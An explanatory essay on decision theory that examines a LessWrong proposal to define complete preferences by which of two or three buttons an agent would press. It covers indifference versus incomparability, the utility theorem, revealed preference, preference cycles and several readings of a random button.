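# Defining a complete preference ordering by which button an agent would press

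## Preference, indifference and incomparability

A preference ordering ranks options by how good an agent takes them to be. Economists and decision theorists usually assume that the ranking is complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them as equal. This assumption seems much stronger for world states, which are full descriptions of how things might be, than for flavours of ice cream. One way to guarantee completeness is to define preference by behaviour. The agent is offered two buttons, each of which would bring about one world state, and it counts as preferring the state whose button it would press. Pressing a third button, which chooses at random, counts as indifference. A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, suggested this definition in reply to another member's question of 13 May 2018.

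AK (2018) raised the question in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* after reading AI papers in which an agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a real number to every world state. The usual justification is a theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), whose first assumption is completeness. So any agent with a utility function over world states must be able to compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed, all else equal in each case. AK had no idea how to make that comparison reliably, and thought this was very different from being indifferent between the two.

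One commenter in the thread found the example easy and would give up Shakespeare, because he is a single writer, while all foods except peach ice cream are nearly all foods. The commenter granted that other pairs remain very hard, such as the loss of Shakespeare against some well-chosen number of dust specks (a stock LessWrong example of a trivial harm). AK also admitted that "all else equal" leaves a lot open, including where the ice cream comes from. Whichever pair is used, the important difference is between ranking two things as equal and having no ranking of them, and it is easy to miss without definitions.

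### Four answers for a pair

Weak preference, written A ≽ B, means that A is at least as good as B in the agent's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, logicians usually start with this relation for convenience and derive the others from it. For any A and B, A ≽ B can be true or false, and so can B ≽ A, which gives four cases.

| A ≽ B | B ≽ A | Name | Meaning |
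|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A (A ≻ B) | A is better |
| no | yes | strict preference for B (B ≻ A) | B is better |
| yes | yes | indifference (A ∼ B) | the two are equally good |
| no | no | incomparability | the agent has no ranking of the two |

An indifferent agent has compared A with B and holds both weak preferences. In the bottom row the agent holds neither, which some authors call a preferential gap or noncomparability. In both of the last two rows the agent strictly prefers neither option, so an observer who knows only that much cannot tell which row the agent is in.

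Von Neumann and Morgenstern distinguished indifference from incomparability in a footnote on indifference curves, the lines economists draw through all the bundles of goods that a consumer ranks as equal. They wrote that points on the same curve are not instances of incomparability.

An agent can be in the bottom row for more than one reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies gaps in a preference ordering by what it would take to close them. Sometimes the agent lacks information or has not thought enough, and further reflection would uncover exactly one ranking. Sometimes the agent could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which it will be. Sometimes the gap will not close at all, because the advantages on each side can't be weighed against each other. For example, a person may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the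 extinction of the giant panda. AK's remark about not knowing how to compare the two worlds fits any of the three. If it is the first kind, then AK has a ranking but has not found it yet, and the complaint about completeness is much weaker.

### Completeness and transitivity

Completeness is the condition that for every pair A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. It excludes only incomparability, the bottom row of the table. An agent that ranked all possible worlds as equal would satisfy it.

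People often don't need a complete preference ordering to make a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers the first to each of the others. She doesn't need to rank the remaining four.

Transitivity is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Neither completeness nor transitivity implies the other. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A has ranked every pair, so her preferences are complete but not transitive. A shopper who ranks one basket above another only when it holds more of everything has transitive preferences but leaves many pairs unranked.

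Transitivity of weak preference carries over to strict preference and to indifference, and it also yields a mixed law:

If A ∼ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

Indifference between A and B gives A ≽ B, and B ≻ C gives B ≽ C, so A ≽ C by transitivity. If C ≽ A also held, then together with A ≽ B it would give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A is strictly better than C.

If an agent ranks two options as equal, both compare the same way with any third option. This need not be true of incomparable options. If A and B are incomparable and B ≻ C, then A may be better than C or incomparable to it, since transitivity allows either. AK's objection to the button proposal, later in the same thread, depends on the law about equally ranked options.

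A well-known counterexample to transitivity uses 1,000 cups of coffee, ranging from no sugar to 999 grains, each with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might call each neighbouring pair equally good. Transitivity would then make the first and last cups equally good, but a drinker who dislikes sugar prefers the first. One natural reply is that the drinker was wrong to treat "I can't taste a difference" as "these are equally good". The same reply is relevant to proposals to infer indifference from an agent's failure to discriminate.

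### Lotteries and the utility theorem

Completeness and transitivity put options in order but do not, by themselves, give meaning to the distances between them. A utility function of the kind AK had read about is supposed to do both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to define the distances. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery that gives it a probability of 100%.

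In their example, a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can test whether the step from milk to coffee is bigger or smaller than the step from coffee to tea by offering the person a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that a 50–50 chance device will fill with either tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, then coffee is closer to tea than to milk in their preferences. Asking the person to judge the sizes of the steps by introspection is hopeless, or at least hard to reproduce.

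The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. Suppose that tea has utility 1, milk 0 and coffee 0.6. A glass with a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of milk has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the person takes the coffee. If the chance of tea rises to 80%, the glass has expected utility 0.8, so the person takes the glass. At exactly 60%, the person is indifferent. In practice, one measures the utility of coffee by finding the chance of tea at which the person is indifferent, and that chance is the utility.

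The theorem gives the conditions under which this works for all of an agent's preferences at once. Textbooks now usually list four axioms:

- **Completeness.** The agent ranks every pair of lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity.** If L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. This is what guarantees a break-even point for the coffee.
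- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery does not change which of the two is better.

If an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern divided their axioms differently. They grouped completeness and transitivity together as a complete ordering and treated the rest as rules for combining lotteries.

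The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms. It gives no reason to think that any agent does, so someone who doubts completeness can accept the proof.

### Why a single number needs completeness

No theorem can drop completeness and still give each world state one real number that matches the agent's weak preferences exactly, with A ≽ B exactly when A's number is at least as high as B's. Any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no pair of numbers can represent two states the agent doesn't rank. This has little to do with lotteries. If the peach ice cream world gets 40 and the world without Shakespeare gets 55, the second is better. If both get 50, they are equally good.

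The measuring procedure breaks down at the same place. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1962) imagined a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed. The person is unwilling to name the odds at which the two break even. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea has a utility of 1, the utility of cocoa should be the break-even chance of tea, but there is no such number. The stated preferences imply only that it would have to lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Picking 0.5 would attribute to the person an exact indifference, and a ranking of every lottery on either side of it, that the person never expressed.

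Several utility functions together can still represent the agent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, the remaining standard axioms are enough to guarantee such a representation. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Two functions are enough for the cocoa drinker, one giving cocoa a utility of 0.25 and the other 0.75. A 50–50 lottery of coffee and tea has an expected utility of 0.5 on both, which is higher than cocoa's on the first function and lower on the second, so the drinker does not rank the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had foreseen a similar idea, a utility with many dimensions, but set it aside as more complicated and less satisfactory.

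### Doubts about the axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not confident that completeness was true. They wrote that it might even be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor say that the two are equally desirable. They called how often this happens "a question of fact" that deserved further study. They defended the assumption mostly by arguing that the rival method of indifference curves needed it too.

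Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up costing $750,000 a year and a partial one costing $250,000. Of 104 subjects who chose between them directly, 48% chose the full clean-up. Another 170 subjects saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good, which implies a ranking of the original pair. Only 12% of those answers favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count someone as having a preference only if it survives irrelevant changes of presentation, and by that definition many people have no preference here. The results are also consistent with people ranking the programmes each time, but differently depending on how the experimenter asks. On either interpretation, it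 is hard to find in the results the clear intuition about every pair that the theorem assumes.

Findings like these are compatible with treating completeness as an ideal that people fall short of, but Aumann doubted it even as an ideal. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. The others also describe real people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a norm. Some choices concern highly hypothetical situations that a person will never face, and the person may feel unable to reach an honest decision about them. Others are too complex for intuition, and the person might prefer to make no decision at all. Some people, like the cocoa drinker, have rough preferences and no wish to make them precise. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force decisions in such cases. I think the choice between peach ice cream and Shakespeare fits his first kind,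 the highly hypothetical.

So far, preference has meant a judgement about which option is better, and a person can withhold a judgement more easily than an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, if preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, then completeness holds automatically, provided that the agent must choose something. The button proposal defines preference in this way.

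## How two buttons produce a complete relation

The commenter who proposed the buttons was building on an earlier comment in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* that described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way of rewriting one function as another. The input is a comparison function, Comp, which takes two world states and returns whether the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. If Comp obeys the axioms, the theorem turns it into a comparison of expected utilities. But the theorem doesn't specify what Comp is for a real person or machine, so anyone who applies it has to choose an interpretation.

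The comment first interprets preference as behaviour. We let the agent cause either state and observe what it does. If it is still thinking when time runs out, or chooses at random, we count the two states as equal. The commenter wrote, "The possibilities are fully enumerated, so completeness holds."

The button proposal is a more concrete version of this, in which the agent acts by pressing a button and shows indifference by pressing one at random. The proposer said this defines the full preference ordering in a way that is "complete by construction". Unlike the earlier comment, the proposal has no rule for an agent that presses neither button.

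### The recording procedure

For n world states and two buttons, the procedure is:

1. Take a pair of states, A and B, that has not come up yet.
2. Offer the agent a button for A and a button for B.
3. If it presses the button for A, write down A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. If it presses the button for B, write down B ≽ A and not A ≽ B.
4. Repeat until no pairs remain.

Each of the n states has n − 1 possible partners. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At one offer per pair, ten states take 45 offers and a thousand take 499,500. Completeness also covers a state paired with itself, which needs no button because we can stipulate A ≽ A for every state.

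Nobody could run this as an experiment, because the first press would bring about an entire world state, and the agent, if it still existed, would face the second pair from inside that state. The offers therefore have to be hypothetical, and the relation consists of what the agent would press if each pair were the only one it ever saw.

With two buttons, the record has no ties between different states, although people do seem to be indifferent sometimes. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects could select several options from the same menu, and the preferences inferred from their selections typically included a non-trivial amount of indifference. The random button allows ties by adding a third possible entry, in which both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold.

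The procedure offers the agent every pair of different states A and B, and the agent presses a button each time. Pressing the button for A records A ≽ B, pressing the button for B records B ≽ A, and pressing the random button records both. The record therefore contains at least one of the two relations for every pair, which is all that completeness requires.

The proof assumes only that the agent presses one of the two buttons. Flipping a coin for each pair would also produce a complete relation, with heads for A and tails for B. So would an agent that always presses the left button, even if it never reads the labels. If the experimenter happens to put the alphabetically earlier state on the left each time, this agent's choices will rank the world states alphabetically, and the ranking will be transitive as well as complete.

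We can also keep the agent fixed and change the recording rule. Suppose an agent thinks about the peach ice cream world and the world without Shakespeare until its time runs out. The earlier comment counts this as a tie, which makes the relation complete. If we leave the pair blank instead, the same behaviour gives an incomplete relation. So completeness here comes from the rule. AK asked whether an agent can compare every pair of worlds, but an agent that can't may still press a button every time.

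Another commenter in the thread argued that a gap in an agent's preferences is probably a fault in our model of the agent, because a real system that faces a choice "is going to do something". This is a good reason to expect the agent to press a button, but not yet a reason to think that it chose the button by comparing the two worlds.

### Samuelson and revealed preference

The idea of defining preference by choice goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists had once explained choices by the pleasure that people expected from them. By the 1930s many had given up on measuring pleasure, but they still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. In 1938 Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as defining preference through choice without mentioning mental states. According to Econlib's *Paul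 Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left the consumer better off. Wong, a commentator on the theory, quotes Samuelson's claim that it "included all the elements of the previous analysis".

The simplest definition in this tradition counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears, apples count as at least as good as pears for her. The button rule is this definition applied to sets of two options. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, calls the strict preferences that pairwise choices reveal the "base relation". Tyson gives these preferences special weight because no other options are present to complicate matters.

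Records of real shopping don't usually yield a complete relation. If a shopper always buys bread when apples and pears are both on the shelf, we can't tell from her purchases how she ranks apples against pears. Two of Tyson's conditions on choice close such gaps. Decisiveness requires the agent to choose at least one option from every non-empty menu, and universality requires the theory to specify a choice for every possible menu. The proof of completeness uses universality to ensure that the offer of A against B is included, and decisiveness to ensure that the agent presses a button when given it. Tyson treats decisiveness as practically part of what a choice function is, but thinks universality is a rather more substantive assumption. It is especially substantive when the options are world states, since almost none of the offers could ever take place.

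Most economists have not followed Samuelson in doing away with mental states. Whether a button press is a preference is a separate question from whether the presses cover every pair of options.

### What the test takes for granted

The relation is complete as long as the agent presses one of the two buttons for every pair of options. The record of those presses matches the agent's own ranking only if several other conditions hold, and each condition that fails makes the record wrong in a different way.

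The agent has to press one of the buttons. If it presses neither, the pair is left unranked and the relation is incomplete, unless a rule like the one in the earlier comment counts the pair as a tie. That tie could be badly mistaken. Pressing neither button leaves the actual world as it is, so an agent may refuse to press because it prefers the actual world to both of AK's worlds, even if it has no doubt about which of the two is worse.

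The agent also has to understand both states. *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, a forum post, ends with a person in a room with two buttons, labelled "one mile is heavier than one hour" and "vice versa". The person could press either, so a press isn't evidence that the question meant anything. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the buttons in the world-state test cause things instead of just being labelled with sentences. But a full description of a world would be far too long to read, so the agent would have to go by a summary, such as "the only food is peach ice cream", which fits a huge number of different worlds. Its presses would then rank summaries, and they might change once the agent learned where the ice cream comes from.

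The method also assumes that the agent trusts the buttons. If an agent that prefers B suspects that someone has swapped the wires, it will press the button for A to get B. If it suspects this for every pair, the record will reverse its true ranking. The reversed record is still complete, and it is transitive if the true ranking is, so an observer could not find the error by checking for consistency. An agent that believes neither button does anything may press whichever is closer.

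The test also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest, Erna, can take the last apple or have no dessert. She politely has no dessert, although she would take the apple if there were an orange as well. In her record of two-option choices, no dessert ranks above an apple. We could fix this by redescribing the outcome as "taking the last apple", but then the outcome includes the choice. For world states, the description would have to include who pressed the button. A person might believe that the world without Shakespeare is the better of AK's two worlds and still refuse to be the one who erased him. This person's record would still rank the peach ice cream world higher.

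Finally, the agent has to answer the same way each time. Suppose that each day it is equally likely to have the ranking A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. An experimenter who records the majority choice for each pair over many days will therefore record a cycle, even though the agent's ranking is transitive every day. If the experimenter instead records one press per pair, each on a different day, and the days are independent, the presses form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

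*Transitivity of preferences* reports that models of this kind, in which people vary between transitive rankings, are consistent with the data from many of the studies designed to elicit intransitive choices. A cycle in a button record is therefore only weak evidence of a cycle in the agent's preferences.

### Complete records that are not orderings

A preference ordering has to be transitive as well as complete, and the proof doesn't cover transitivity, although the proposer called the result an ordering. Three states form three pairs, and the agent can press either of two buttons for each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible records. In one of them the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in another it makes the opposite choice for each pair. The other six records match the six ways to rank three states from best to worst. Four states form six pairs, which gives 64 possible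 records, of which 24 are free of cycles.

With n states, there are 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible records, and n! of them have no cycles (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, the number of ways to order n things). If a record has no cycles, moving repeatedly from a state to one that beats it never leads back to an earlier state, so it must end at a state that nothing beats. Since every pair has a winner, this state beats all the others. Putting it first, removing it, and repeating the process with the remaining states gives a ranking that agrees with every press. Each ranking corresponds to exactly one record, so there are as many records without cycles as there are rankings.

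| States | Pairs | Possible records | Free of cycles | Share free of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

The last column also gives the probability that an agent choosing buttons by coin toss would produce an ordering. The relation is complete however the agent presses, but an ordering of ten states would be strong evidence that its presses follow some rule. That rule might have nothing to do with the worlds, as with the agent that always presses the left button.

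A cycle rules out a utility function, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Even an ordering of states is not enough for the utility theorem, whose axioms are about lotteries. The agent would also have to choose between buttons for lotteries, and its choices would have to satisfy continuity and independence. The earlier commenter predicted that any real agent's choices would break some of the other axioms.

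An agent's choices can form a cycle even if the agent isn't careless. Suppose it picks the fairer of two worlds when the difference in fairness is large, and the richer one otherwise. World A is very fair but poor, B is middling in both respects, and C is unfair but rich. The agent presses the button for B over A and for C over B, because those differences in fairness are small. It then presses the button for A over C, because that difference is large.

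In *Preference Structures* (2018), the economists Nishimura and Ok give each agent two relations. The first contains only the rankings that the agent finds easy, such as $10 over $5, and is transitive but may have gaps. The second contains all the agent's choices between pairs of options, including hard ones such as two complicated lotteries, and is complete but may have cycles. An outside observer can see only the second, because nobody else knows when the agent is sure. The button record is a relation of the second kind, whereas AK's doubt was about the first.

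The two relations must fit together in two ways. A choice must agree with any ranking the agent is sure of. Also, if the agent is sure that A is at least as good as B, and it chooses B over C, then it must be willing to choose A over C. So a cycle of three states can arise only if the agent finds all three pairs hard. The second condition is reasonable, as Nishimura and Ok argue, but the agent that looks at fairness first might not satisfy it. If that agent is sure about A over C, where the difference in fairness is large, its other two presses break the condition.

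In this model, forcing a choice on every hard pair removes the gaps but makes cycles possible. *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) states the same trade-off bluntly in its subtitle: "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both".

Under the Weak Axiom, revealed-preference theory's test of consistency, an agent that chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X when both are available. The test can't detect a cycle among pairs that the agent sees once each, because it compares choices from two menus that both contain X and Y, and two different pairs never share both members. Offering A, B and C together would expose the cycle, because whichever state the agent picked, it would already have rejected that state in favour of one of the others. Tyson quotes Kenneth Arrow's observation that, in the classical theory, choices from pairs determine the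 choice from any menu, but this doesn't hold for an agent whose recorded choices form a cycle.

### Answers, ideals and source code

The earlier comment gives four interpretations of Comp. The first is behaviour, and the second is the agent's reply when someone describes the two worlds and asks which it prefers. If the agent answers that they are equal, or that it can't decide in the time allowed, the pair counts as a tie. This makes the relation complete, as the buttons do, and the commenter expected the other axioms to fail here too. People can give stated answers about worlds that no one could ever bring about, but concerns about privacy or status may influence what they say. The rule also records both "I can't decide" and "they are equal" as ties, although they mean different things.

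The third interpretation applies to humans, and defines a person's preference as the choice they would make if they thought faster, knew more and were more like the person they wished to be. The commenter thought that one could specify this choice so that completeness holds, and that the other axioms might plausibly hold too, because most people would like to conform to them. But nobody knows how to compute it, or the similar "ideally considered" preferences that philosophers describe, which a person would have after calm and thorough deliberation with full information and no errors of reasoning. Better thinking would also close only some of the gaps in a person's ranking, so the definition would again have to supply completeness for the rest.

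In the last interpretation, which applies to AI systems whose source code we can read, Comp is whatever code computes the system's preferences. This is the only one of the four for which the commenter didn't assert completeness, and that was right, because a comparison routine might return an answer for every pair of states, but it might also return an error or run forever for some of them. So completeness would be a claim about the system that could turn out to be false, and a programmer could try to check it by examining the code.

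### Leaving out the states that never come up

Both commenters also suggested requiring preferences over fewer options. The first pointed out that a psychologist might ask only about flavours of ice cream, and the utility function would then be valid only for those flavours. The commenter who proposed the buttons added that in practice an agent needs utilities only for the world states it has to decide between, and expected the utility theorem to apply to those in the same way. Another commenter remarked that no one can feasibly push us into a world of peach ice cream.

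AK accepted this for people choosing a route or placing bets in a specified game. But the question was about all possible states of the universe, and justifying the assumption for a shorter list of states doesn't justify it for the full list. Another participant doubted that anyone could draw up the shorter list. We can't tell in advance what problems we will face, so it is useful to be able to decide in every situation, even after a discovery in physics.

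A smaller domain can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. If the agent's only preference cycle runs through A, B and C, leaving out C produces a perfect ordering. Tyson quotes the theorist Herzberger's warning about "gerrymandered satisfaction", in which choice data meet the conditions of rationality only because of gaps at critical points. The omission matters less if C really is impossible, since the agent will never have to act on the cycle.

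Some pairs of options that are hard to compare could arise in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who can't say whether she would prefer the deaths of two particular acquaintances or the death of a particular friend. A rescuer who can reach only one of two boats might have to make that choice. She would end up steering towards one boat, and the procedure would record a strict preference.

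## What a button that chooses at random records

The rescuer choosing between two boats may think the two rescues are equally good, but a procedure with only two buttons can't record this. An indifferent agent has to press one button, and the press is recorded as a strict preference that the agent doesn't have. The experimenter could instead record only A ≽ B when the agent presses the button for A, leaving B ≽ A open, but a single press still couldn't establish a tie, which requires both.

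These false strict preferences can also make a consistent agent look inconsistent. If an agent ranks three worlds as equal and chooses between each pair as if tossing a coin, there is a one in four chance that its recorded preferences will form a cycle, even though its actual preferences are transitive.

The proposal's solution is a third button that chooses at random. It isn't obvious what pressing it means. The earlier comment in the same LessWrong thread counted two states as equal if the agent itself chose randomly between them, whereas the proposal leaves the random choice to the button. By pressing it, the agent could also just be telling the experimenter that the two worlds are equal.

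### Pressing the button as a report

On the report reading, an agent that presses the random button is reporting that it ranks the options equally. The random draw is needed only because something has to happen after the agent has answered. This is close to how economists interpret a consumer who selects several items from a menu. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, quotes the economist David Kreps, who imagines such a consumer saying, "I would be happy with either x or y".

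A report is informative only if the agent knows the convention and is willing to follow it. An agent that cares only about which world comes about has no reason to help the experimenter keep an accurate record. In this respect, treating a button press as a report is more like asking the agent a question than observing its behaviour.

People do seem willing to make such reports. In Gerasimou's experiment, 138 subjects chose from menus of gift-card pairs, each worth £20, and could select as many items as they liked. If they selected everything on the menu that counted for payment, a random draw decided which item they got. A menu of two items is therefore very similar to the three-button test, and subjects selected both items about 16% of the time. They lost nothing by selecting both, but an indifferent subject would, by definition, have been just as happy to select one, so some of the other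 choices may also have been ties. Gerasimou excluded three other subjects who selected everything on every menu, because their choices gave no information about their preferences.

### Pressing each button half the time

Under the frequency reading, the experimenter offers the same two buttons many times and records a tie if the agent presses each about half the time. This doesn't require a third button.

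Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, used this definition in an early laboratory attempt to measure the utility of money. They needed to find gambles that their subjects ranked as equal to not gambling, but it is hard to say what behaviour would show this. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, asks whether the subject would have to dither, and for how long. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed their answer from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who found that people's judgements fluctuate when they compare stimuli such as the brightness of two lights. He therefore counted a light as brighter if a person judged it brighter more than half the time. Mosteller and Nogee likewise counted a subject as indifferent if he accepted and refused a gamble equally often.

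Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. In each gamble, the subject could refuse to play or roll five dice against a poker hand shown on a card. He won a stated amount if he beat the hand and lost 5 cents if he didn't. The experimenters kept the odds fixed and looked for the prize at which he would play half the time. Suppose that refusing has a utility of 0, losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, and the chance of winning is 1/6. If the subject is indifferent to a gamble with a prize of utility u, then

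(1/6) × u + (5/6) × (−1) = 0,

so u = 5. Repeating this with other odds gave several points on each subject's utility curve. It worked for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic.

Requiring an agent to press each button exactly half the time is a demanding standard for a tie. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has about a 25% chance of pressing each button five times in ten trials. An agent that presses the button for A with a probability of 60% has about a 20% chance of doing the same. The experimenter can therefore hardly tell these agents apart from ten trials, and has to choose how far from half still counts as a tie.

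Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, avoided this problem by defining indifference by the underlying probability of a choice instead of its observed frequency. Two options are stochastically indifferent if a person who has to choose between them would choose each with a probability of exactly 1/2. But these probabilities were hard to estimate. In a pilot study, people who were offered the same pair of wagers repeatedly almost always made the same choice again, even though the two wagers had the same average payoff, so nearly every estimate would have been 0 or 1. Davidson and Marschak suspected from the subjects' remarks that the subjects were remembering their earlier answers, and in the main experiment they never offered a subject the same pair twice.

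Repeated offers of world states would have to be hypothetical, so the experimenter could stipulate that the agent forgets each offer before the next. This might make the problem worse, because a computer program that starts every trial in the same condition and has a fixed rule for breaking ties will press the same button every time. For example, a program that ranks A and B as equal and breaks ties alphabetically will press the button for A in every trial.

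People also seem to break ties in ways that aren't random. Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, asked 101 students to compare pairs of options, such as two baseball players described by their batting averages and home runs. One number was missing from each pair, and the students filled in the value that would make the options equally good. They then had to choose between the two options. In 78% of these choices, they picked the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important. A week later, 80% of their answers were the same. If they had tossed coins, both figures should have been about 50%.

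These students may not have been indifferent. The experiment on the polluted beach found a similar difference between filling in values and choosing. MacCrimmon and Siu had also criticised the fill-in method because its questions are hard to answer and don't motivate people to think carefully. In response, Slovic ran another experiment in which people identified combinations of money and cigarettes they ranked as equal by deciding which ones they would accept in place of a reference bundle. Of the nine subjects whose results he analysed, only two showed no consistent pattern in their later choices between these combinations, and one of those two said he had been choosing at random. Slovic acknowledged that both methods might have failed to find ties, perhaps because people gave too little weight to the more important dimension when they equated the options. If the ties were genuine, most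 people don't break ties in a way that the frequency reading would detect.

An even split can also occur without indifference. Suppose a person ranks A above C above B on half of all days, and B above A above C on the others. Between A and B, the person presses each button equally often, and the same is true between B and C, but the person always presses the button for A when the alternative is C. The frequency record shows A ∼ B and B ∼ C, but A ≻ C, which violates transitivity. Yet the person had a transitive ranking every day and never ranked two worlds as equal. Davidson and Marschak's conditions for a utility function exclude this pattern, but those conditions are assumptions about the agent that the frequencies alone don't guarantee.

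### The random button as a lottery

On the lottery reading, the random button is another option, which gives a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B. The agent presses it only if it finds this lottery at least as good as having A or B for certain. This reading fits the original definition best, because the agent is again choosing what to bring about and doesn't have to send a message.

Suppose that the agent has complete preferences and maximises expected utility, and that A has a utility of 10 and B has a utility of 6. The random button is worth

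0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8,

which is less than 10, so the agent presses the button for A. The same happens whenever the utilities differ, because the average of two different numbers is always below the higher one. Even if B were worth 9.99, the random button would be worth only 9.995. Nor does it matter for this result that the draw is fair. A button with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B would be worth 9.6 in the original example, and the agent would still prefer A for certain.

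If A and B are both worth 7, the random button is also worth 7. The agent then has no reason to prefer one button over another, so expected utility theory allows it to press any of the three.

This kind of agent presses the random button only when it is indifferent, but it may also break a tie by pressing one of the other buttons. Every tie in the record is therefore genuine, but some of the recorded strict preferences may be ties broken this way. An agent that never presses the random button leaves the same record it would have left with only two buttons.

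The third button can make an intransitive record more likely. If the agent that ranks three worlds as equal presses each of the three buttons with equal probability for each pair, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely records. Only 13 are transitive, including the correct one, in which all three pairs are ties. The probability of an intransitive record is therefore 14/27, or about 52%, compared with 25% with two buttons. Most of the intransitive records combine ties with strict preferences, such as A ∼ B, B ∼ C and A ≻ C. The random button makes a correct record possible, but the probability of getting one is only 1 in 27.

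### Indifferent selection

Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, uses the term indifferent selection for what happens when an indifferent agent picks one of the options. The statistician Leonard Savage had noted the problem in 1954. Danan gives the agent two preference relations. Its behavioural preferences describe which option it would select, and its cognitive preferences describe which option it likes at least as much. He assumes that both relations are complete, and that if the agent likes A strictly more than B, it selects A over B. If it likes A and B equally, it may select either.

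Under these assumptions, the two relations can disagree only about ties. If the agent selects A, it can't like B strictly more, because then it would have selected B. So it likes A at least as much as B, and the experimenter can record A ≽ B, but can't conclude from the press that B ≽ A is false.

This leaves a lot of room for error across a whole record. In one of Danan's examples, an agent chooses between bundles of two goods. It always takes the bundle with the larger total quantity and, when the totals are equal, the one with more of the first good. The agent might care about both the total and the amount of the first good. It might care only about the total and use the first good to break ties, or it might be indifferent between all bundles and be following an arbitrary rule. All three preferences are compatible with the same choices. By the same reasoning, an agent indifferent between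 all possible worlds could produce any record.

Economists usually exclude indifferent selection by assuming that an indifferent agent will randomise in a way that an observer can see. Danan objects that this assumption is hard to justify. An indifferent agent sees no harm in selecting A, so it has no reason not to. It could also randomise privately, such as by tossing a mental coin and pressing the button for whichever world came up. The experimenter would see an ordinary press and record a strict preference. Danan's objection applies to the random button because it detects only the randomising that the agent leaves to it.

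The mistake can have practical consequences. Danan imagines a social planner who must select A or B for two people. The first strictly prefers A and chooses it. The second is indifferent but happens to choose B. Moving from B to A would be a Pareto improvement, meaning it would make someone better off and nobody worse off. But a planner who treats both choices as strict preferences will think the two people disagree, and may leave B in place if it is the status quo.

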